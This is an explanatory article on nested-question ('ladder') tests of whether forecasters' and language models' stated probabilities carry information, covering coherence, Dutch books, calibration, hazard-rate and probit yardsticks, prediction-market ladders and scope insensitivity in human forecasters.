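# Nested-question tests of whether a model's stated probabilities carry information

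## Why a stated probability may say nothing

A nested-question test checks whether a forecaster's stated probabilities depend on the question. The tester asks about the same event several times, changing only the deadline or the size of the event, and sees whether the answers change as they should. The forecaster can be a person, but recent interest is mostly in large language models, programs that produce text and will give a percentage for almost any event a user describes.

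Suppose a user asks a model how likely a certain volcano is to erupt within one year, and the model answers 30%. In a new conversation, with no record of the first, the user asks about the same volcano over the next ten years, and the model again answers 30%. Either answer would look reasonable alone, but together they imply zero probability that the volcano stays quiet for a year and erupts in one of the following nine. That is very hard to defend for a volcano, though it could make sense for a one-off event with a fixed date, such as a referendum next spring. More likely, the model tends to give 30% for uncertain events in general.

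### What a probability forecast is, and how to judge one

A probability forecast assigns a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) to an event that will either happen or not. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid treats a weather forecaster's number as a degree of belief given the information available at the time, and says it need not come from an explicit model. Bets make this idea more exact. Your probability of rain is 0.3 if you think 30 cents is a fair price, whether you are buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.

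Whether a language model has a belief behind the number it states is less clear. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treat the consistency they measure as a property of the model's responses, which may or may not match anything that could be called its true beliefs. A tester can leave that question open, because the tests use only the stated numbers.

A single probability forecast is almost impossible to refute. A forecast that a volcano has a 30% chance of erupting, for example, is consistent with both an eruption and no eruption. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who study how to check forecasts, therefore recommends judging probability forecasts in sets.

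A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* if it agrees with at least one probability distribution. Coherence concerns only how the numbers fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a small example of incoherence, in which someone assigns 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation. That person should be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the person spends $1.02 to get $1 back and loses two cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for any finite collection of events, stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists.

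The guaranteed profit can therefore measure incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar report an especially bad case in which a model gave probability 0.4000 that a stock's next daily return would fall in a range just below zero, 0.3833 for the matching range just above zero, and 0.8167 for the two ranges combined. The parts add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole makes about 0.011 whatever the return is.

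Coherence does not require the forecaster to be right. The same paper gives the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a probability of X% happen X% of the time. For example, a forecaster who gives fifty events a 30% probability is calibrated at 30% if fifteen of them happen.

*Discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster discriminates fairly well if their stated chance of rain averages 60% on rainy days and 17% on dry days, but not at all if it averages 40% on both.

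The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score in a version that added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", which made it twice as large. The figures below use the modern scale, from 0 to 1.

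### Two forecasters who cannot tell one case from another

Brier used an example of ten days, three of them rainy, to ask what a forecaster who cannot tell one day from another should do. Such a forecaster does best by stating the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, which is 30% in this example, every day. The table compares that forecaster with one who always says 50% and an invented third who says 60% on five days, including all three rainy ones, and 0% on the other five.

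| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Average forecast, rainy days | Average forecast, dry days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | Yes | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Always 50% | No | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% on five days, 0% on five | Yes | 60% | 17% | 0.12 |

The base-rate forecaster and the third forecaster are equally well calibrated, but only the third helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella on Tuesday. Dawid likewise says that calibration alone does not make forecasts good, since a forecaster who always quoted the long-run frequency of rain would be well calibrated.

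The base-rate forecaster knows that it rains on 30% of days, and always forecasting 30% earns a better Brier score than always forecasting 50%. But the forecaster knows only about days in general. A tester can expose this limit by checking calibration on a subset of days picked in advance, a method that Dawid also discusses. If rain tends to follow rain, it will rain on more than 30% of the days that follow a rainy day, so the constant forecast will be too low for those days.

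A constant answer can also get a good Brier score when events are rare. A forecaster who says 1% for each of many events, of which 1% happen, scores about 0.01. That looks much better than the 0.12 in the table, even though the forecasts do not separate the events that happen from those that don't. So a good average score over many unlikely events is weak evidence that the forecaster can tell them apart.

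A forecaster that always answers 50% does badly once outcomes are known, but it can look surprisingly good before then. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten logical checks for forecasts and notes that answering 50% to everything passes several of them. The paraphrase check requires two wordings of one question to get the same answer, which they do if every answer is 50%. The negation check requires the probabilities that an event will and will not happen to sum to 1, as 0.5 and 0.5 do. A more elaborate check requires the probability of an event to equal the average of its probabilities given that a second event does or does not occur, weighted by the probability of each case. With 50% everywhere, that average is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

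The constant answer of 0.5 passes seven of the ten checks and fails the three that require different questions to have different answers. One of these requires the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, to equal the probability that both happen. The product is 0.25, but the stated probability that both happen is 0.5.

This matters in practice because models often give 50 as their answer. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) found answers of exactly 50 often enough that they counted them as refusals to estimate and set aside between 2% and 30% of responses, depending on the model.

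### Nested questions

*Nested questions* are pairs in which a yes to one guarantees a yes to the other. If a volcano erupts by 2028, it has also erupted by 2030, and an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 or more is also one of magnitude 7 or more. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) has an example that uses the stages of a competition. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup has to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two answers is wrong, though nobody can tell which from the answers alone.

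A *ladder* is a set of nested questions that differ only in deadline or threshold, and each question is a *rung*. The *horizon* is the time allowed for the event, and the *threshold* is the level a quantity must pass for the answer to be yes.

A ladder is meant to separate templated answers from informative ones. A *templated answer* is a number that comes from habit or a fixed formula, whatever the details of the event. The volcano model's 30% looks like one. An *informative answer* varies with those details in a way that helps predict the event. The difference is easiest to see by comparing two subjects. In the invented example below, four forecasters estimate the chance that each of two monarchs, aged 82 and 41, will stop reigning within one, five and ten years.

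| Forecaster | Monarch aged 82 (1, 5, 10 years) | Monarch aged 41 (1, 5, 10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 30%, 30%, 30% | 30%, 30%, 30% |
| Jumbled | 30%, 20%, 45% | 10%, 25%, 15% |
| Formula | 10%, 30%, 50% | 10%, 30%, 50% |
| Case by case | 8%, 40%, 70% | 1%, 3%, 7% |

Three questions about these numbers need separate answers.

A wider event must never get a lower probability than a narrower one inside it, a rule called *monotonicity*. Of the four forecasters, only the jumbled one breaks it. A language model won't necessarily follow it either. On a related task, where the evidence for an outcome grew stronger or weaker in steps, Cho and Koshiyama found that five models' estimates moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases.

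The flat forecaster's answers are in order, since none is lower than the one before, but they don't change from rung to rung. *Sensitivity* is how far a stated probability moves when the rung changes. Zero sensitivity is sometimes correct, as with the referendum. For a reign that could end in any year, it is a sign that the deadline had no effect on the stated probability.

**Do the answers reflect knowledge of this event?** The formula forecaster's answers rise with the horizon at a believable pace, but they are identical for a monarch of 82 and a monarch of 41. Someone who saw only the first column might well take them for informed judgement. Showing that the formula ignores who is on the throne requires a second subject whose chances ought to differ.

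Differences between a forecaster's answers for different subjects carry information only if they help predict what happens. A forecaster that attached an arbitrary number to each monarch's name would also produce a distinct ladder for each one. The case-by-case forecaster's higher numbers for the older monarch count in its favour because age helps predict when a reign will end, and the tester can know both ages without waiting for either reign to end. For subjects with no such obvious marker, the third question is much harder to settle than the other two, and ladders alone may not settle it.

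### Testing when the right answer is missing

Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score can only be calculated once outcomes are known. For a question about 2036, that means waiting ten years, and the model will be long out of use by then. The usual substitute is backtesting, which means asking the model about past events with known outcomes. Paleka and colleagues give two reasons why this can fail. First, the model's training data may contain the outcome, in which case the test measures memory, and it is often hard to know what the data contained. Second, a new kind of event may have no suitable past cases. Before 2020, for example, there was little to test pandemic forecasts on.

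Some outcomes are never observed. Fluri and colleagues note that if a judge keeps a suspect in jail because a model predicts another offence, nobody will learn whether the suspect would have offended if released. Similarly, the question "if the central bank cuts rates in March, will unemployment fall?" has no answer if the bank leaves rates unchanged.

A consistency check can be run on the day the model gives its answers. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions resolving by or in 2028 and turned them into 3,000 consistency checks. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a single trading day two, five and ten years ahead. The arbitrage profit averaged 0.0080 at two years, 0.0070 at five and 0.0077 at ten. These figures don't depend on what the stocks do. They show that the answers conflict with one another, but they don't measure how far any answer is from the truth.

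Software engineers faced the same difficulty long before language models. Testing a program normally requires a *test oracle*, a way to know the correct output, and many programs have none. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking relations between outputs instead. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network of two-way links. Checking by hand that a route is the shortest is impractical. But the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester runs the program in both directions, and if the distances differ, the program has a bug. The tester can also pick a point along the reported route and run the program on the two parts of the journey, to that point and onward from it. The two distances must add up to the original total.

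Fluri and colleagues describe their checks as an instance of metamorphic testing, which they applied to chess engines as well as forecasts. No human can say exactly how a hard position should be evaluated, but swapping the two sides' positions, and whose turn it is, must leave the evaluation for the player to move unchanged. They also caution, as software testers do, that finding no bugs does not mean there are none.

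The route example shows that whether a test catches an error can depend on which relation the tester picks. A broken program that returned a distance of 34 for every pair of points would always pass the reversal check. It would fail the check on the two halves of the route, because 34 plus 34 is not 34. Monotonicity has the same weakness as the reversal check, since giving the same probability on every rung of the ladder satisfies it. To catch flat answers, a tester has to look at how far the probability moves from rung to rung. Logic fixes the direction of that movement, but fixing the amount requires a further assumption about the event.

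## What coherent answers to nested questions look like

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a county will record more than 100 measles cases next year, and also a 30% chance that it will record more than 200. These answers are coherent, but they imply a strange forecast in which the county has no chance of recording between 101 and 200 cases.

Call "more than 200 cases" A and "more than 100 cases" B. A implies B. So B can come about in two ways that exclude each other: either A happens too, or B happens without A. The probabilities of exclusive events add, which gives

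P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A).

No probability is below zero, so P(B) is at least P(A). This proves monotonicity for any pair of nested questions.

In the measles example, "B without A" means 101 to 200 cases, and its probability is 30% − 30% = 0. The forecaster gives a 70% chance of 100 cases or fewer, a 30% chance of more than 200, and no chance of anything in between. Nobody could rule out that range, though an outbreak might well jump past it. If the forecaster also says 30% for "more than 10,000", they give no chance to anything from 101 to 10,000 cases. The volcano forecasts likewise gave the later years no chance.

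A forecaster who breaks the rule is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. The jumbled forecaster gave the older monarch's reign a 30% chance of ending within one year and a 20% chance of ending within five. A bettor can therefore sell that forecaster a $1 ticket on the one-year outcome for 30 cents and buy a $1 ticket on the five-year outcome for 20. If the one-year ticket pays out, so does the five-year ticket, so the bettor keeps at least ten cents.

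Subtracting neighboring probabilities in a ladder gives a probability distribution. Economists do this with prices from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) gives an example from July 2025. A contract on the US central bank's interest rate being above 4.0% after its December meeting cost $0.40, and one on the rate being above 4.25% cost $0.22. Read as probabilities, these prices imply a 22% chance that the rate would be above 4.25%, an 18% chance that it would be above 4.0% but no higher than 4.25%, and a 60% chance that it would be 4.0% or lower.

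Real prices sometimes imply a slightly negative probability for one of these ranges. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026), which builds such distributions for monthly inflation, attributes this to causes such as out-of-date quotes, sets the negative values to zero and rescales the rest. That is sensible when the goal is the best distribution, but a tester looking for incoherence should keep the raw numbers.

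If the chance of a rate above 4.25% is 22%, monotonicity allows any probability from 22% to 100% for a rate above 4.0%. A tester who says 23% is too low has to assume something about interest rates.

### How fast a probability should grow with the deadline

For deadlines, the simplest assumption is a constant *hazard rate*. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cut a period of length t into n short pieces. In each piece the chance of the event, if it has not yet happened, is about ht/n, so the chance of getting through all n pieces without it is about (1 − ht/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches exp(−ht). The probability that the event happens by time t is therefore

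p(t) = 1 − exp(−ht).

We can apply this without computing h. The chance that nothing happens in ten years is the chance that nothing happens in one year, raised to the tenth power. If the volcano has a 30% chance of erupting within a year, it has a 70% chance of staying quiet, and 0.7 to the tenth power is 0.028. The ten-year answer should therefore be about 97%, rather than 30% again. Researchers asked people about the fall of Syria's president Assad within three and six months. In that case, the chance that he stays in power for six months should be the square of the chance that he stays for three.

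| Chance within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |

Small probabilities grow almost in proportion to time, while large ones level off as they approach 100%, so raw differences between time horizons are hard to compare. When the horizon lengthens from one year to ten, a rise of nine points from 1% and a rise of 67 points from 30% both fit a constant hazard rate.

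The *horizon slope* puts them on one scale. Start from 1 − p = exp(−ht) and take natural logarithms, which gives −log(1 − p) = ht. Take logarithms again:

log(−log(1 − p)) = log h + log t.

Plotted against log t, the left-hand side is a straight line with a slope of 1. The hazard rate only moves the line up or down, so rare and common events have the same slope. For two rungs with probabilities p₁ and p₂ at horizons t₁ and t₂, the slope is

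[log(−log(1 − p₂)) − log(−log(1 − p₁))] / [log t₂ − log t₁].

A flat pair of answers has a slope of 0, and a pair that breaks monotonicity has a negative slope. A pair that includes an answer of exactly 0% or 100% has no slope, because the logarithms are undefined there.

Engineers have long used the same plot to study how long parts last. According to *Weibull Plot*, from the US standards agency NIST, lifetimes fall on a straight line in this plot if they follow the Weibull distribution, a common model of time to failure. The slope of the line is the distribution's shape parameter. *Weibull Analysis*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, explains that the hazard falls over time when the shape parameter is below 1 and rises when it is above 1.

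For the monarch aged 82, the case-by-case forecaster gave probabilities of 8%, 40% and 70% for one, five and ten years. The slope is 1.13 from one to five years and 1.24 from five to ten. Both are above 1, so the implied hazard rises, as it should for someone in their eighties. The formula forecaster ignores the monarch's age but still gets plausible slopes of 0.76 and 0.96, so a slope near 1 doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about the event.

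Limited evidence on how well a constant hazard rate describes real events comes from Polymarket, an online exchange where traders buy and sell contracts on questions such as "Will X happen by this date?" Nechepurenko (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, measured the time from the opening of a market to the event. A constant rate adequately fitted 18 military and geopolitical events, with half of the events expected within 2.9 days. It did not fit 16 regulatory decisions, because some were scheduled announcements that came within two days and others followed formal deliberations of 30 to 170 days.

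These samples are small, and a test on 18 events would detect only large departures. Nechepurenko also used only markets where the event happened before the deadline, so the fitted rate of 0.241 per day describes how soon an event happened, given that it happened. Applied to military events in general, that rate would make almost any event nearly certain within a month.

In a companion paper, *ForesightFlow* (2026), Nechepurenko calls the constant rate "a deliberately weak baseline". It needs only one number and doesn't assume that the event is more likely at any particular time in the period. Testers are right to treat it as weak too. A slope far from 1 is a reason to ask what is special about the event, and it counts against the forecaster only if there is no good answer.

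### How fast a probability should fall with the threshold

For thresholds, the usual yardstick is the normal distribution, the bell curve. Suppose the forecaster's belief about a quantity X is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. X exceeds a threshold c when (X − μ)/σ exceeds (c − μ)/σ. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is below z. Since the bell curve is symmetric,

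P(X above c) = Φ((μ − c)/σ).

The *probit* reverses Φ: it turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1, and that of 16% is about −1. Taking the probit of both sides gives

probit of P(X above c) = (μ − c)/σ.

This is a straight line in c with slope −1/σ, and it crosses zero at the mean. The slope is gentler when the forecaster is more uncertain.

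For the interest-rate contracts, the probit of 0.40 is −0.25 and the probit of 0.22 is −0.77, so the line falls by 0.52 over a quarter of a percentage point, or about 2.1 per point. A normal belief with that slope has a standard deviation of about 0.48 points and a mean of about 3.88%. It implies probabilities at other thresholds too, about 60% for "above 3.75%" and 10% for "above 4.5%".

Any two points lie on a line, so only a third rung can test the normal assumption, and it might well fail here. A rate above 4.5% would have required the central bank to raise rates, while traders were mostly debating how far it would cut them, so it would have been sensible for a forecaster to say 2% instead of 10%. Like the constant hazard rate, the normal curve gives a rough expectation rather than a correct answer.

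Assuming a normal belief is still useful for exposing answers that barely change between thresholds. Suppose the measles forecaster changes the second answer slightly and now says 30% for more than 100 cases and 29% for more than 200. Under a normal belief, these answers imply a standard deviation of about 3,450 cases and a mean of about minus 1,700. These figures are implausible partly because a count of cases cannot be negative and can vary by large factors, so the logarithm of the threshold would be a better scale. But the answers are still implausible on the logarithmic scale, where one standard deviation would multiply the number of cases by more than ten billion.

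### When a small change is right

Some ladders ought to be nearly flat, and a tester who does not expect this will accuse good forecasters of using a template.

The clearest case is an event with a fixed date, like the referendum mentioned earlier. If the vote is on 15 May, the proposal has zero chance of passing by 30 April, and about the same chance of passing by 30 June as by 31 December. The answers should therefore be zero for every deadline before the vote and the same number for every deadline after it. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) calls such events time-fixed and contrasts them with time-varying events, which can happen at any moment, giving floods, deaths, insolvencies and wars as examples. For time-varying events, it is much harder to defend giving the same probability for every deadline.

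An event may also depend on an opportunity that expires. If a company's takeover offer lapses on 30 June, it may well succeed before then, but a later takeover would require a new offer. The probability of a takeover by a given date should therefore climb until the end of June and then level off, although a later takeover remains possible.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate has a similar effect, even with no window. A forecaster might think it equally likely that a government is in serious trouble, with a hazard rate of 0.5 per year, or secure, with a rate of 0.02. The chance that it falls is then 21% within one year and 59% within ten. The horizon slope is only 0.58, even though the rate is constant in either case, because a government that survives the first few years is probably secure. Forecasters rarely know the hazard rate of a political event, so slopes somewhat below 1 should be normal.

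Rounding can hide differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. An event with a 0.02% chance per year has a 0.2% chance over ten years, but a forecaster who answers in whole percentages will say 0% both times. At the other end, a constant rate of 1 per year gives 99.3% after five years and 99.995% after ten. The slope of the exact numbers is 1 in both cases, but it can't be recovered from the rounded ones. Kalshi's price limits have a similar effect, because a contract cannot cost less than $0.01 or more than $0.99. Diercks and colleagues sometimes find two thresholds with equal prices, mostly near these limits.

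Rungs can also lie outside the range of plausible values. Angelini's distributions for monthly US consumer price inflation have a median standard deviation of about 0.10 percentage points, around a typical mean of 0.25%. A normal belief with those values gives 69% for inflation above 0.2%, 31% for above 0.3% and 7% for above 0.4%, so an informed forecaster's answers should change a great deal across these rungs. They should hardly change between "above 1%" and "above 2%", since both probabilities are close to zero, even though the gap between these thresholds is ten times as wide. How much the answers should change depends on the size of the gap in standard deviations and on whether it falls where the forecaster is uncertain.

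### A strike on Iran by February, March or December

In early 2026, Polymarket traders could bet on whether the United States would strike Iran by various dates. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports the prices on 21 February, one week before the strike. This ladder has one steep stretch and one that is nearly flat. The daily chances in the last column are calculated from the prices, assuming a constant hazard rate between consecutive deadlines.

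| Deadline | Days ahead | Price | Daily chance since the previous deadline, if no strike yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 7 | 0.20 | 3.1% |
| 31 March | 38 | 0.63 | 2.5% |
| 31 December | 313 | 0.75 | 0.14% |

The prices are in the right order. The horizon slope uses −log(1 − p), which equals 0.223, 0.994 and 1.386 at the three rungs. Between February and March, this quantity grows by a factor of 4.46 while the horizon grows by a factor of 5.43. The slope is log 4.46 / log 5.43, or about 0.88, close to the slope of 1 that a constant hazard rate would give. Between March and December, the quantity grows by a factor of only 1.39 while the horizon grows by a factor of 8.24, so the slope drops to about 0.16.

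Someone who saw only the March and December prices might suspect that they came from a template. The December deadline is more than eight times as far away as the March one, but the December price is only 12 points higher. If the daily chance had stayed at its level for March, the December price would have been above 0.99.

But there was a good reason for the hazard to fall. *US-Iran news* (2026), a live page from the German broadcaster DW, covered the days before these prices. On 19 February President Trump said that 10 to 15 days was "pretty much the maximum" he would give Iran to agree to a deal over its nuclear programme. That period ended in the first week of March. US outlets were also reporting that the military could be ready to strike that weekend. If March ended without a strike, the most likely explanations would have been a deal or a decision to hold back, and either would have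 made a strike later in the year less likely. The prices fit this reading, since they imply a 32% chance of a strike between April and December if none had come by the end of March.

The traders may have had other reasons, which we can't tell from the prices. Still, the example shows that a low slope between two rungs does not prove that a forecaster is using a template. Here, the steep first part of the ladder is evidence against one, because a forecaster who always said about 70% would not have said 20% for the end of February.

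Prices are also an imperfect record of what traders believe, because a buyer's money is usually locked up until the contract settles. A contract that settles later is therefore worth a little less at the same probability. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, estimate this discount on Polymarket at roughly 3% to 7% a year from contracts whose outcome was almost certain. The discount lowers the later rungs most, which flattens a ladder, but it is too small to explain the Iran prices. Correcting them for a discount of 7% a year up to each deadline raises the December figure from 0.75 to about 0.79 and the second slope from 0.16 to about 0.21.

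Forecasting tournaments introduce a different distortion. Organisers often score a forecast as soon as the event happens, so a forecaster who prefers earlier rewards cares most about the cases where it happens early. Hoga and Lehmann prove that such a forecaster does best by overstating the chance of an early event, and they find strong evidence of this in data from the forecasting site Metaculus. A tester who compares a model's ladder with a human one should therefore not assume that the human ladder has the right shape.

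### Whether an event happens, and when

The Iran ladder is one of 338 that Fan and colleagues built from 1,551 Polymarket contracts on geopolitical questions. Of these ladders, 282 had usable same-day prices for at least two deadlines. Counting each ladder once for every such day gives 12,573 ladder-days. A later deadline was priced more than 0.02 below an earlier one on only 0.6% of them.

Traders have a financial reason to keep prices in order, since anyone who spots a later deadline selling for less than an earlier one can make the riskless trade described above. No comparable mechanism corrects a language model's answers when it answers each rung in a separate conversation. So the 0.6% is better read as what is achievable when someone is comparing prices across the whole ladder than as a standard for isolated answers.

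The study's main idea is to split a ladder into two forecasts. The price of the last deadline is the probability that the event happens within the period. Dividing the price of an earlier deadline by this price gives the probability that the event happens by the earlier deadline, if it happens within the period. On 21 February, traders gave a 75% chance of a strike by the end of the year and a 20% chance of one by 28 February. If a strike came by the end of the year, the chance that it would come by 28 February was therefore 0.20/0.75, or about 27%, and the chance by the end of March was 84%.

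Fan and colleagues separately scored the forecasts of whether and when the event would happen, using the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. They then measured how much better the market's prices scored than a reference forecast that lacked the information being tested. For whether the event would happen, the reference was the share of similar ladder-days whose event did happen. For when it would happen, the reference kept the market's price for the last deadline but spread it over the days using a constant hazard rate.

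In the Iran ladder, a constant rate that reaches 75% by 31 December gives 3% by 28 February and 15% by 31 March, while the market gave 20% and 63%. The strike came on 28 February. Using these three rungs alone, and conditional on a strike, the market had given the correct interval about 6.6 times the probability that the constant-rate reference did, a gain of 2.7 bits (each bit is a doubling of the probability given to the outcome).

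That was an unusually good day. Over all ladder-days, prices gained 0.25 bits on whether the event would happen and only 0.04 bits on when, so 13% of the information in prices concerned timing. Measured as a reduction in the score's average penalty, the timing gain was 9%, with an interval from −7% to 26%, so there may have been no gain at all. The 338 ladders come from only 45 groups of related conflicts, so there is less independent evidence than the number of ladder-days suggests.

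The same Iran markets were also sometimes badly wrong about dates. On 14 January the contract for a strike by 31 January reached 0.78, but no strike came that month. The contract for a strike by 28 February traded near 0.6 at the end of January but had fallen to 0.07 one day before the strike. Prices can be correctly ordered and vary strongly with the deadline, yet still imply the wrong month.

One day before the event, the most heavily traded contract was priced at 0.5 or higher for all 51 central-bank decisions in the study, which had known dates, but for only 56% of the unscheduled geopolitical events. For the unscheduled events, prices were much higher for later deadlines. Among the 72 with at least two deadlines still trading one day before the event, the median price was 0.43 for the nearest deadline, typically about two days after the event, and 0.72 for the farthest, typically about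 five weeks after it.

Of the timing information, 96% came from days when prices already implied at least a 50% chance of the event happening by the last deadline. When prices implied less than a 20% chance, even people betting their own money placed the date worse than the constant daily probability did. This matters when judging a forecaster's ladder for an unlikely event.

Fan and colleagues also tried a more complex reference, a Weibull distribution fitted to how quickly events had occurred in other conflicts, but it predicted the dates less accurately than the constant daily probability. A tester who wants an expected pace for geopolitical events of this kind therefore has little reason to start with anything more complicated than a constant daily probability.

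## How people answer nested questions

Traders who can see every price in a ladder rarely leave the prices out of order. People who see only one question have nothing to compare it with, and psychologists have found that they often give nearly the same answer even when the deadline or the size of the event differs greatly from one person's question to another's. This weak response to size, number or duration is called *scope insensitivity*.

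The best-known example concerns money rather than probability. In a survey published in 1993, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their household would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, a second group read 20,000 and a third read 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the amount rose by 10% when the number of birds rose a hundredfold.

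The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argues that people answered an easier question. Judging what 20,000 birds are worth is hard, so people picture one bird struggling in black oil and name a sum that matches how upset they feel. The picture doesn't include the number of birds, so the number has almost no effect on the sum. Kahneman calls this *attribute substitution*. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) gives an example from the forecasting tournaments he has run since the 1980s. People asked whether a famous newspaper columnist or an unknown retired irrigation specialist is the better forecaster may instead judge which of the two has higher status.

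If feelings drive the answers, people should be less sensitive to scope when a question is more emotional. *Frozen by stress*, a study that also reviews earlier research, describes an experiment on this by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich. People offered about as much to save one panda as to save four when the presentation was emotional, but considerably more for four when dots represented the pandas. The paper also reports that people respond less to scope when they judge something in isolation and when a duration is unfamiliar. Both conditions apply to someone asked a single question about the next 25 years.

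### How much insensitivity is reasonable

The bird survey mattered in court because, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, US governments wanted to use surveys to put a dollar figure on harm to wildlife that people valued but would never see. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing the rules for such claims, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether the method was reliable. The panel's 1993 report accepted it under strict conditions. One condition was that a survey should count as unreliable if its answers did not respond adequately to the scope of the damage. Economists call a check for this response a *scope test*.

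The panel did not say how large an adequate response would be. NOAA's draft rules of 1994 required only a statistically detectable difference between the answers of groups that read about smaller and larger harms. Arrow, Solow and two other panel members objected that NOAA had misread them. With enough respondents, even a two-dollar difference becomes detectable, though it could still be far too small to be plausible. Ladders of probabilities have the same problem, because answers can rise as the deadline gets later, but by much too little.

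Testers can show each group of people one version of the question and compare the groups, or show everyone all the versions and compare each person's answers. The second test is easier to pass, because anyone who has just said what they would pay to save 2,000 birds can see that saving 20,000 should be worth at least as much. Passing it shows that people accept this rule when they can see that it applies, but not that the number of birds influenced their first answer. Comparing groups is a stricter test, but it needs large groups because some people care much more about birds than others do.

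Defenders of the surveys replied that the bird survey was unusually bad. It had also told respondents that the three numbers were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so people could fairly have concluded that the harm was small in every case. Their other reply was a 1997 review of the published scope tests by the economist Richard Carson, which found that most tests comparing separate groups of people did detect a response. Desvousges and two colleagues answered in 2012 that few of those tests had checked whether the response was large enough.

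The other reply was that some insensitivity makes sense. A household with a limited budget may care a great deal about saving some birds and much less about each further thousand. It may also think of the payment as a contribution of a customary amount to a good cause. This defence is hard to refute because no one can calculate what 200,000 birds should be worth to someone who would pay $80 for 2,000.

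Inconsistent answers are harder to defend when the questions ask for probabilities. The course notes *Cognitive Biases* ask readers for the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area in the next month, and then for the chance in the next year. At a constant hazard rate, a reader who said 15% for the month should say about 86% for the year. The tendency of earthquakes to cluster might justify an answer of 75%, but nothing could justify 20%.

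### Three months or six for Assad

The best-known test of this kind on real forecasters was about the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, whose government was fighting a rebellion in early 2012. The psychologist Barbara Mellers ran it within the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers that recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournaments from 2011 to 2015. Each year the project labelled the most accurate 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters" and grouped them into teams.

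Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe the test in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. One randomly chosen group of superforecasters gave the probability that Assad's regime would fall within three months, and another gave the probability for six months. Two groups of ordinary forecasters did the same. Nobody answered both versions, so the test compared different people's answers. Kahneman had predicted that the deadline would make no difference to the answers.

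| Forecasters | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | 6-month answer at a constant hazard rate | Horizon slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 41% | 64% | 0.05 |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% | 0.76 |

The last two columns follow from the averages. The ordinary forecasters' answers imply that Assad had a 40% chance of falling in the first three months and then, if still in power, less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. The superforecasters' answers imply 15% and then about 11%, a modest drop that is reasonable for forecasters who are unsure of the hazard rate.

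The ordinary forecasters seem to have based their probabilities on the balance of arguments for and against Assad's survival, such as army defections and support from regional allies. Those arguments are the same whatever the deadline. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists sensitivity to scope among the skills that superforecasters acquired, citing the group's 2015 paper for the finding. The term there means adjusting probabilities to the time, region and quantity in a question.

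The Assad figures are an extreme case. In Mellers's other examples, ordinary forecasters did adjust, but still too little. Tetlock's accounts of the periods also differ. In a later session of the 2015 class, he gave them as six and twelve months. The slopes would be the same, because the second period is still twice the first.

A bigger difficulty is that these figures are averages over people who may have disagreed widely. Suppose half of a group gives Assad a 5% chance of falling within three months, the other half gives 75%, and everyone adjusts correctly for a period twice as long. The average is then 40% for three months but only 52% for six, and the slope is 0.51 even though nobody has made a mistake. Disagreement can therefore explain part of a low slope, but it could explain averages of 40% and 41% only if nearly everyone was almost certain one way or the other, which is unlikely.

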